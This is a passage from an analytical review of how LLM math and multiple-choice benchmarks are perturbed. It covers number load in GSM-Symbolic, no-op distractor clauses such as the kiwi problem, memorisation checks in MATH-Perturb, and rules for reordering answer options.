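Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the experiment on 20 of the models and compared the numbers in the source questions with those in the variants. For any value N, one can calculate the share of integers that are no larger than N in each set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any N. It was 0.12, with the variants shifted towards larger numbers. The reported p-value, below 0.001, overstates the evidence because it treats every number as an independent draw, although variants of one template have a lot in common. Still, a gap of 12 percentage points is large enough to take seriously. It contradicts the statement in *GSM-Symbolic* that the range of numbers does not increase significantly, although that statement was based on the answers and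 this measurement on the questions.

To test whether the shift matters, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum runs over every integer n written in digits in the question. It ignores fractions and number words such as "three" or "half", and treats 0 as 1. The logarithm rises by one for each extra digit, so γ is roughly a count of digits.

One GSM8K question is about a woman who gets out toys for her nephew: 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 14. A variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, so the answer is 90. The number loads are

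- source item: 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.14
- variant: 1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 = 7.38

Both questions require the same two steps, but the variant's load is 2.24 higher. One of the models tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total from that sum instead of the reverse, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is arithmetic, but the second is harder to classify.

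### A statistical model with a term for each template

A model that cannot handle a template will fail most of its fifty variants, so the variants are not independent pieces of evidence. The original analysis also ignored the sampling error in accuracy on the 100 source items. After critics objected, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in a later version that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They defend their own assumption that a true reasoner who solves a problem will solve every renamed copy of it. They believe people come very close to this but offer no human data.

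Długosz and colleagues dealt with the dependence by fitting a generalised linear mixed model to each language model's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βV + δγ + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 0 for a source item and 1 for a variant. The random effect uₜ lets each template t have its own difficulty. The coefficient β measures whether variants are harder than source items from the same template, and δ measures the effect of number load. The model is close to the item writers' formula, with number load as a suspected radical. They fitted the model without γ and then with it. To judge significance, they repeated each fit 2,000 times on random samples of whole templates.

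Without γ, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. When number load was added, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8. The table gives the results for all eight as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high on variants, for example when a 50% chance falls to 33%.

| Model | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with number load controlled | Still significant? |
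|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |
| Gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Gemma-2-9b | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma-2b | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Mathstral-7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |

For some models, number load clearly matters. Each additional unit of γ multiplied Mistral-7B-Instruct's odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.77. At that rate, the 2.24 extra units in the toy problem would lower a 50% chance to about 36%, even though the required reasoning is the same.

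But an effect can lose significance without disappearing. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, whereas Gemma-2b's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. That still raised Gemma-2b's p-value from 0.030 to 0.081, past the usual threshold of 0.05. The 12 non-significant results don't rule out an effect either. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. However, these drops are not independent evidence, because every model was tested on the same 100 source items, and if those happened to have easy numbers, every model's accuracy would drop. Testing 20 models also makes chance findings likely, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

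The replication also removed the largest drop in the 2024 results, Gemma-7b's fall from 50.0% on the source items to 25.6% on the variants. The original table lists the same variant score and spread for the instruction-tuned version, which scored only 33.0% on the source items, so the variant result was probably copied from one row to the other. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma-7b, it scored 48.0% on the source items and 47.7% on the variants.

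### Different reasons for failing

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same questions with four other prompts. Two asked for a solution in words, one of them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer ran, so the model had to set up the calculation but not carry it out.

Phi-2's drop persisted with both prompts in words, at 8 and 17 points, but disappeared with both code prompts. The researchers conclude that its main problem is arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop persisted when they only reworded the worked examples but disappeared with the headings, which they interpret as trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B dropped significantly only with the original prompt. Number load did not explain their drops, and the researchers found no explanation other than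 patterns learned in training. Llama-3-8B had a different problem. Rewording the examples cut its accuracy on the source items from 55% to 21% and produced many empty answers, which the researchers compare to people failing at two tasks by attempting both at once.

These are reasonable hypotheses, and the researchers present them as such, but the evidence for some is weak. Gemma-2b's gap closed partly because the headings lowered its score on the source items from 21% to 12%. Phi-2, whose reasoning they describe as largely intact, also made errors unrelated to large numbers. One question was about hiring a car from 3 PM to 9 PM with one hour free, which leaves five paid hours. Phi-2 doubled the price every hour and continued to at least the forty-sixth hour.

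The study covers only open-weight models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its measure of number load leaves out decimals, the kind of operation and how each model splits numbers into tokens. The study shows that the drop cannot support a claim as general as the 2024 hypothesis about reasoning, because the new numbers made the questions harder for some models and the remaining drops seem to have several causes. It does not show that the hypothesis is false.

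### Same answer, longer problem

Algebra makes it much easier to change a problem's difficulty without changing its answer. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) generated 35,368 problems from 100 university-level ones, such as integrals and limits. One group of variants inserts expressions that always equal 1, for example sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). Multiplying by 1 can make a problem far more tedious but cannot change its answer, so a limit that equalled e^(1/4) still does.

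GPT-4.1 without code tools fell from 79% on the source items to 38.7% on these variants, and o4-mini fell from 95% to 79.0%. Shalyt and colleagues see the decline across their variants as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns. But in their own results SymPy, a conventional algebra program with no training data, also fell, from 100% to 21.9%. Its perfect starting score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had used such programs to check the source items. Still, the drop shows that the rewriting alone can make a solver fail even if it has memorised nothing. SymPy does not recognise two of the five harder expressions as equal to 1.

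As a control, the researchers confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, so not knowing the identities does not explain the drop in performance. But doing all the simplifications in one problem is still harder. A solver that handles each insertion correctly 95% of the time will get through four of them only 81% of the time. Shalyt and colleagues accept that the variants are harder and describe them as stress tests of the ability to work in steps. This use is fair as long as nobody reads the drop as a loss of the original skill.

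Another variant reflects worse on the models. Replacing every added symbol with the number 1 lengthened some expressions by only 3% to 4% and clearly left the mathematics unchanged, yet accuracy fell by half or more in some cases. The extra work can hardly explain so large a drop. More likely, the models depend on the familiar form of the problem or have trouble with the odd notation, which contains unnecessary factors of 1.

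### Simple changes and hard ones

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed *MATH-Perturb* to separate the two kinds of change. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems, and had mathematically trained PhD students write two variants of each. The simple variant has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard variant looks almost as much like the original as the simple one does, but the original method no longer works and the new one requires more skill.

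On average, models lost little on the simple variants and much more on the hard ones. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the source items, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. o1-mini's score on the simple variants shows no sign of memorisation, but comparing only its source and hard scores could suggest that it had memorised a sixth of the benchmark. Checking text similarity would not have prevented this mistake, because an embedding search for each variant's source almost always found the right problem, for hard variants as well as simple ones.

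Of the benchmark's 279 source items, 164 come from the part of MATH that its creators released for training and 115 from the part meant for testing. Scores should fall in both groups if the simple changes made problems harder, but mainly in the training group if models had memorised those problems. The score of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on the testing problems. The score of MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the testing problems. This is much better evidence of memorisation than a drop alone, because the testing problems act as a control for difficulty. The evidence is less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-turbo, which lost more than 5 points on the testing problems. Those problems are also public and may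 have been in the models' training data.

The hard variants can still reveal memorisation, but only through the errors. One source item asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. They must therefore sit in consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant right in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of its mistakes it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues also read 20 of o1-mini's errors on hard variants and attributed 40% to memorisation. The sample is small and the classification takes judgement, but by their count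 the other 60% had ordinary causes such as miscalculation or a missed case.

### The same 100 problems in 2026

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) used a language model to write variants of the 100 source items of *GSM-Symbolic* at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the variants, leaving 4,473. Some were paraphrases, and others had typing errors or a different layout. Unlike the 2024 variants, these kept the original numbers, so larger numbers cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

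The four models tested were not new by then. The strongest, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 98.0% of the source items correctly. It scored 96.5% on paraphrases, an average weighted toward heavily changed texts, and about 99% on typing errors and new layouts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within 3 points of its starting score of 94.3% on all three. The two weaker models lost much more accuracy on some changes than on others. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.2% with typing errors, but only to 68.5% with paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini did fairly well on both but lost more than 20 points when the problem included irrelevant or unnecessary text.

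Golsefid also reports a combined curve, on which o4-mini falls from 98% to 65% at the highest level of severity. This drop doesn't measure how the model copes with harder versions of the same task, because the top level includes questions with an impossible premise. The correct response to those is to point out the problem, which o4-mini did less than a tenth of the time. For the other changes to the problem text, the levels measure how many characters changed rather than difficulty. A new layout can change much of the text without making the problem harder, while a few new digits made the toy problem harder.

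## When is an added sentence really irrelevant?

A tester can also keep a problem's original text unchanged and add a no-op clause, a statement meant to have no bearing on the answer. The metamorphic relation is then that the answer must stay the same. The necessary arithmetic also stays the same, which avoids the trouble that new numbers caused in *GSM-Symbolic*. But the test is valid only if the clause is irrelevant, which depends on how people read the problem as well as on the mathematics.

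### Shoe sizes and a young father

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a large test of this kind, GSM-IC, from 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. They added a sentence about Claire's father, who twenty years ago was three times as old as Jessica.

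The researchers wrote templates for the added sentences and varied three features: whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with the characters, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the solution unchanged. This gave 58,052 variants, of which they used 4,000.

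OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with one worked example and a chain of thought, solved 95.0% of the source items and 72.4% of the variants. It solved every sampled variant for only 6 of the 100 problems. Whether the added sentence was on topic mattered most, with accuracy at 63.1% for on-topic sentences and 80.7% for off-topic ones. The size of the added number changed accuracy by only about 4 points.

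Some of the errors are wrong under any reading of the text. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's soap costs $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model multiplied $8 by 10 and then by 12, and answered $960.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. With the same prompt, the model solves about 60% of an unselected set of GSM8K problems, so it had probably barely solved some of the chosen ones, and almost any rewording would have made it fail a few. The study did not include a neutral rewording to measure this effect.

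Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025), in *DIMSUM*, declined to use the set because many of its added sentences make the text awkward or incoherent. In their example, a problem about a bank balance suddenly gives the shoe size of the customer's brother as 80. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, object that such sentences are too easy to spot. Even the on-topic sentence about Claire's father oddly makes him 32 now and 14 when Claire was born. The answer doesn't change, but a careful reader may suspect a misprint.

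An added sentence unrelated to the story is easy to dismiss. Making it more relevant to the story makes it a better distractor, but also makes it more likely to affect the correct answer.

### The five small kiwis

The sentences added in the no-op variants of *GSM-Symbolic* are much closer to the story. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's total and got 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

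Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses like this to their templates and found large drops in accuracy for every model they tested. The table compares accuracy on the same templates with and without the added clauses.

| Model | Without clause (%) | With clause (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
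| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The study's headline drop of up to 65% seems to be measured from Phi-3-mini's score on the original benchmark, so it includes the effect of the new names and numbers. The drop from the clause alone is slightly smaller but still very large. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, and that this is a critical flaw in their grasp of mathematical concepts.

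Their other published examples differ in how defensible the models' answers are. In one, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the problem asks what he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is clearly wrong because the problem asks for the current cost. Another asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Donated bread still costs money, but the word "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, which strongly suggests that it should affect the answer.

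Wrong answer keys could fully explain GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% only if about a third of them were wrong. But o1-preview gave the expected answer to 77.4% of the questions. If both models received the same questions, then on at least 14% of them o1-preview gave the expected answer and GPT-4o did not, so a capable solver can reach the answers in those keys. Plainly wrong keys therefore can't account for all of GPT-4o's drop, although ambiguous questions might, since two good solvers can read the same question differently.

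### Why readers expect every fact to matter

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people interpret what others say by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. His maxims for speakers include "Be relevant" and not giving more information than the occasion requires. If a driver says she is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver will infer that the garage is probably open, since the reply would otherwise be pointless.

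The same habit affects how people read the kiwi problem. The writer had no need to mention the small kiwis, so the reader looks for a reason, perhaps that Oliver threw them away or that they don't count. The word "but" makes these readings more plausible because it often introduces an exception. From the maxim, though, the reader can infer only that the fact matters, not how. To reach 185, the solver must also assume that Oliver no longer has the small kiwis, and neither model stated that assumption. A more careful answer would be 190, or 185 if he discarded the small ones, but a test that scores a single number leaves little room for that answer.

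*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) argues that people write mathematics for other people, and that logically superfluous information can legitimately affect how a reader interprets it. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote word problems from equations and then tried to recover the equations. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reversed order only 0.2%. Models are evidently sensitive to how a problem is presented, but the experiment did not include superfluous facts, so it supports the Gricean explanation only indirectly.

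School textbooks also shape what pupils treat as relevant. *Word problems*, a review by Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015), reports that textbooks generally imply that every problem has a solution and that every number in it is relevant. In a study the review describes, 97 first- and second-graders read that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and had to say how old the captain was. The question has no possible answer, but 76 of the children worked one out from the numbers. Some school problems deliberately include irrelevant information, but most reward pupils for using everything they are given.

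The captain problem shows how strong the convention is, and that children who follow it may still be able to add. But nobody regards their answers as good reasoning. A model that subtracts the small kiwis out of the same habit makes an understandable error, but it is still an error if the text clearly gives 190.

Evidence on how pupils cope with superfluous numbers is mixed. Daroczy and colleagues report that distractors raise error rates, and Shi and colleagues cite older studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, less accurate. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, expected the same effect. She gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six matched problems with and without a superfluous number. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race and 248 drop out, and pupils must work out how many finish. In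 the matched version, the contestants also come from 10 countries. Within each grade, performance did not differ between the two types.

That result is a useful benchmark for this sort of distractor, but it does not apply to the kiwi problem. The number of countries describes the contestants without singling out any who might not count, and it does not suggest an operation, whereas "but five of them" suggests a subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human results on their no-op problems, so it is unknown how many pupils would answer 185.

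Sharma and colleagues offer a linguistic argument for 190. In their analysis, each clause of a text relates to an earlier one. A "narration" clause moves the story forward, while a "background" clause describes something already in it and is not part of the main calculation. The kiwi clause switches from an action (picks) to a state (were smaller), which is a typical sign of background. When they gave models a description of these relations, every model they tested solved the kiwi problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the description, which in effect labelled the clause as unnecessary. The result therefore shows that models can disregard the clause once it is labelled, but it does not establish that an ordinary reader would disregard it.

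We can test the Gricean explanation directly by telling or showing a model that some facts may be irrelevant, which removes its reason to use them all. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, but most of the drop caused by the irrelevant sentences remained. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved no-op problems in the prompt, each with a solution that disregarded the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is good evidence that assuming every fact matters doesn't fully explain these models' errors. But code-davinci-002 is now very old, the other two models are small, and nobody has published the same check for GPT-4o on the original clauses.

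### What happened when auditors removed the doubtful clauses

A re-run in March 2026 removed clauses that a reasonable solver might use. It tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared, and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its no-op problems, so the experimenters made their own. They took ten versions of each of the 100 templates and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause for each version, using the three published examples as a guide. They discarded malformed text, which left 945 clauses.

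Two language models then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses (12%) irrelevant, even though the writer was told to produce clauses that left the answer unchanged. The other judge, a Claude Opus model, found 36% irrelevant. For example, GPT-5.5 accepted "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" in a problem about counting children, but rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" as an irrelevant clause.

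With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. With only the truly irrelevant ones, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, whichever auditor chose the clauses. The experimenters concluded that the models had sensibly used information that might matter.

Model improvements cannot explain why the drop disappeared for GPT-4o, because this same model had lost 32 points in 2024. The result also shows that the effect depends on the content of the added clause, since not every superfluous number lowers GPT-4o's accuracy.

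It is less clear that the rejected clauses were all unfair, because some left questions that a careful reader could still answer. One clause did break its question. It said that three of a player's baskets turned out on review to be worth two points instead of three, which changes the score, so the old answer key is wrong and a model that recalculates is right. But another clause gave last month's sale price, which most people would ignore when working out what something costs today. GPT-5.5 kept a clause about unpaid days off that a worker had taken in February because the question concerned a later period, yet it rejected the sale price clause, which also describes an earlier time.

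The auditors' agreement was also low, with a kappa of 0.32. This is partly because they differed in strictness, with one passing 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. But the low agreement also means that "truly irrelevant" was not a well-defined category for the two models. The drop vanished under either auditor's selection, so this finding doesn't depend on the stricter auditor being right.

A more serious problem is that this kind of filter may keep only the easy clauses, because the clauses furthest from the calculation are both the most clearly irrelevant and the easiest to ignore. Using language models as auditors makes this worse. If they share the tested models' tendency to use every number in the calculation, they will label as ambiguous the same clauses that are likely to mislead a model. The filter would then remove evidence of the weakness along with the bad questions. People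 who solved the problems without knowing the answer key could show whether a clause was ambiguous or only misled the models, but the re-run had no human auditors.

The zero is also imprecise because so few clauses remain. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score will vary by about 4 points either way on 117 independent questions, and by a little over 2 points on the roughly 340 clauses in the larger selection. Questions from the same template are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The re-run can therefore rule out a drop near 30 points on the clauses it kept, but not a drop of 3 or 4 points.

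The experiment also can't settle what was wrong with Apple's own clauses. The experimenters argue that their unfiltered set must be similar to Apple's because it produced a similar drop. This is weak evidence, because ambiguous clauses in one set and fair but difficult clauses in the other could produce the same drop. Without the original problems, nobody can count how many would survive an audit.

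### A control with the same length and numbers

Later in 2026, Qu and Gomes reported a substantial drop with hand-picked clauses in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They too had to rebuild the missing dataset. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one that left the calculation unchanged and was plausible enough to distract. A program then adapted the clause to the names and numbers in each version of the problem, producing 5,000 questions in all. The researchers read a random sample to confirm that the answer was the same and that the clause was not trivially easy to ignore.

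The researchers also wrote two kinds of filler for comparison. The first uses the same numbers as the no-op clause but puts them in a description that suggests no calculation. They matched the two versions in length by adding phrases such as "as noted" to the shorter one. The second replaces the numbers with words such as "some". If length alone caused the drop in accuracy, both fillers would lower accuracy as much as the no-op clause does. If extra numbers caused it, only the first filler would.

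With a chain of thought, Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.0% on the source items, 94.1% with the digit-free filler, 89.8% with the filler that had numbers, and 78.0% with the no-op clause. The researchers repeated the comparison on two smaller models. The table gives the drops in points, calculated from unrounded scores, and includes a set in which the extra clause does require another calculation.

| Model | Digit-free filler | Filler with numbers | No-op clause | Clause that needs a step |
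|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

Extra length thus has almost no effect. Extra numbers have a modest one, and most of the drop comes from what the clause appears to mean. (The paper describes the first filler's effect on Llama as about half that of the no-op clause, but its own figures make it less than a third.)

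In the last column, a clause that makes the problem longer and adds a calculation causes a smaller drop than one that requires no work. The extra reading and thinking therefore can't be the main reason for the drop. A tendency to use every stated fact would explain the pattern well, since it leads to the right answer when the clause matters and the wrong one when it doesn't.

The filler cannot show whether that tendency is unreasonable in a given case. It matches the no-op clause in length and numbers but not in ambiguity, because the researchers wrote it to suggest no calculation. Accuracy would fall in the same way if a hand-picked clause gave readers a fair reason to change the answer. The paper reports no independent audit and no human attempts at the problems.

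The errors were also concentrated in certain templates. Llama-3.3-70B got about 1,100 of the 5,000 no-op questions wrong. In 720 of those cases, its solution used a number that appeared only in the added clause, and those 720 came from just 37 of the 100 templates. Since every version of a template has essentially the same clause, one ambiguous clause can spoil dozens of questions. A few careful readers could settle much of the matter by judging whether those 37 clauses are really irrelevant.

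Qu and Gomes also traced the failure inside the model. They replaced its internal representation of a no-op question with that of the matching filler question, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in the early layers but had almost no effect by layer 36 of 80. They take this as evidence that the clause corrupts the model's plan of which operations to perform, but leaves its reading of the story and its arithmetic intact. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads. This is evidence about where the decision happens, but a sensible decision to leave out five kiwis would also be part of the plan, so it doesn't show whether the model's interpretation was reasonable.

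The two 2026 studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Qu and Gomes selected clauses for their power to distract, while the auditors in the re-run removed any that a solver might reasonably use. The studies also tested different models, and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models had no worked examples in the prompt. The filler with numbers, which is in practice a no-op clause with very little ambiguity, lowered the three models' scores by 2 to 8 points. This is perhaps the least disputable result in either study, and it shows a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the 2024 results suggested.

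### Criteria for a valid no-op clause

The first requirement is that the answer does not depend on the added sentence under any reasonable reading. The way a problem is built can guarantee part of this. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2025) represents each problem as a graph in which every quantity is a point and arrows connect it to the quantities it depends on. Anything outside the path to the answer becomes a distractor, and a program then turns the graph into a story. The distractors are irrelevant in the graph by definition, but the story's wording can suggest a connection that the graph lacks, so people still need to try the finished problems.

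The wording should not present the clause as an exception or a condition. Yang and colleagues tell their generator to avoid "but", "however" and "though", a rule that would exclude the kiwi clause as published. They also forbid unclear pronouns and remarks that reveal the clause is irrelevant, such as that someone "doesn't buy any". The clause should fit the story, which rules out shoe sizes in a bank problem. A good way to do this is to describe the same kind of object in another person's possession or another context, as *DAGGER* (2026) does for problems in Bangla. Similarly, one of Yang and colleagues' examples gives the number of slices in a medium pizza when the character has bought only large and small ones.

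A clause can leave the answer unchanged and still add work for the solver. Another example from Yang and colleagues adds a $5 service fee on bills over $26 to a problem where the bill is $25. The fee doesn't apply, but the solver has to calculate the total and compare it with the threshold to know that. Yang and colleagues reject a clause unless a language model judges that it makes the problem harder. This is reasonable for practice material, but a clause chosen this way does not preserve the problem's difficulty.

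Whether this disqualifies a test depends on the ability the test is meant to measure. Real problems often include irrelevant facts, so choosing the relevant ones is arguably part of solving them. A tester who wants to measure that skill can use demanding clauses. If the claim is about arithmetic or following a chain of steps, choosing facts is an extra demand, and the tester also needs a control item where the model only has to identify which of the stated facts are needed.

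The comparison should also include filler of the same length with the same numbers, and each template should have several different clauses so that one poorly chosen clause cannot dominate the result. Auditors should label the clauses before testing any model, and the report should give separate accuracy figures for clear and doubtful clauses rather than discard the doubtful ones. Recording each wrong answer can help identify the cause of the error. In the kiwi problem, an answer of 185 suggests that the extra clause misled the model, while 180 is more likely an addition error.

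A small change would fix the kiwi problem. The new version could say that Oliver picks double Friday's number on Sunday, and that five of those kiwis come from the tree by the gate. The last clause still has a number and singles out some of the fruit, but it gives no reason to think that Oliver lost or discarded those five. A model that answers 185 to this version has made a mistake that can't be justified by Grice's maxim.

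## When may answer options be reordered?

Unlike adding a no-op clause, reordering the options of a multiple-choice question neither adds nor removes words. The metamorphic relation is that the system must choose the same answer, whatever letter that answer now has. A program can shuffle thousands of questions and work out the new letter of each correct answer, but a tester still needs to read some of the questions, because an option's meaning can depend on its place in the list, and a set of options can be easier to compare in one order than in another.

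### Options that depend on their place

Four kinds of option can make the answer key wrong or ambiguous after a shuffle.

| Option | Original question | Shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| "All of the above" | Which number is prime? A. 2; B. 3; C. 5; D. All of the above. Key: D | A. 2; B. All of the above; C. 3; D. 5. Option B now covers only the 2, and every option is defensible. |
| "Both A and B" | Which gas is noble? A. Helium; B. Neon; C. Nitrogen; D. Both A and B. Key: D | A. Helium; B. Nitrogen; C. Neon; D. Both A and B. The key is now false, and A and C are both right. |
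| An option that names another option's letter | Who may sign? A. Either partner; B. Only the senior partner; C. As in B, but with a witness; D. Nobody. Key: C | With A and B swapped, C lets either partner sign, so no option gives the right rule. |
| "None of the above", moved from last place | What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney; B. Canberra; C. Perth; D. None of the above. Key: B | A. Sydney; B. None of the above; C. Canberra; D. Perth. Option B is now true as well, since only Sydney is above it. |

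The last case is easy to miss because "none of the above" was a wrong answer in the original. "None of the other answers" would avoid the problem, since it means the same in any position. Checking a single shuffled version may not reveal the fault, because some shuffles are harmless. For example, swapping helium and neon leaves "both A and B" true.

Such options are uncommon in MMLU. *None of the Others* (2025), which needed questions without them for a different test, searched MMLU automatically and kept 13,470 English questions. The benchmark's test set has 14,042, so about 4% were probably unsuitable. A random shuffle moves the last option three times out of four, which would leave about 3% of the shuffled questions with a doubtful key. The share can be much higher in other exams. In UNED-Access 2024, an exam collection the paper also used, almost all the psychology questions had "None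 of the other answers" as their fourth option.

### Options that are easier to read in order

In other questions, the correct answer survives any shuffle but the difficulty may not:

- **Numbers:** 10, 20, 40, 80 becomes 40, 10, 80, 20.
- **Dates:** 1789, 1815, 1848, 1871 becomes 1848, 1871, 1789, 1815.
- **Degrees:** "never, sometimes, usually, always" becomes "usually, never, always, sometimes".
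- **Cases to try in turn:** one MMLU question asks whether a polynomial passes a test known as Eisenstein's criterion. The options are "Yes, with p=2", "Yes, with p=3", "Yes, with p=5" and "No", so a solver can work down the list.
- **Long options:** a reader may stop at a tempting wrong answer if it comes before the key.

There is little evidence for the last of these. In *A tale of two test setups*, Ene and Webb (2019) noticed that on two questions with long options, some high-scoring physics students chose a tempting option listed before the correct answer. Ene and Webb suspect that these students stopped reading partway, but the order of the questions had also changed.

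Keeping numerical options in order has more support. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) cites test-design research that recommends a logical order, ascending or descending, because a random one may needlessly hinder weaker students. This suggests reversing the list as a simple compromise, since the numbers stay in order and, with four options, every option moves to a new place.

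*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compares reversal with other ways to avoid running all 24 orders of four options. One is cyclic rotation, which shifts the options in a circle so that each appears in every position once. Unlike reversal, it treats all positions equally, but it breaks a numerical sequence at one point, as in 20, 40, 80, 10. Rotation is probably better for measuring a preference for certain positions, and reversal for avoiding changes in difficulty.

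### A procedure for shuffling

Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *LegalBench.PT*, had a practical reason to shuffle. They had used GPT-4o to turn Portuguese law exams into multiple-choice questions, and it put the key in second place far too often. They found 18 questions with options that referred to other options, and applied these rules:

1. Search each option for another option's letter followed by a bracket, as in "Both options a) and b) are possible." If there is one, leave the whole question in its original order.
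2. Search each option for the Portuguese word for "above" together with "none" or "all". Such an option always came last, so keep it there and shuffle only the options before it.
3. Shuffle all the options of every other question.

The procedure is quick and easy to copy, but the search patterns have to suit the material. The first rule would miss "both A and B" written without brackets. The program searched only the options, so it would also miss a question whose text refers to "option b". A metamorphic test should exclude questions left in their original order. The model gets the same text twice on these questions, so it will usually satisfy the relation, and counting them makes it look more consistent than it is.

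It also helps to audit the option orders afterwards, as Ni did in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (October 2026). The study tested whether false advice could make the model Qwen3.5-27B abandon correct answers. Its questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, which Ni cut to four. Ni first screened 3,000 questions and treated one as known only if the model answered it correctly in seven trials, five of which used random option orders.

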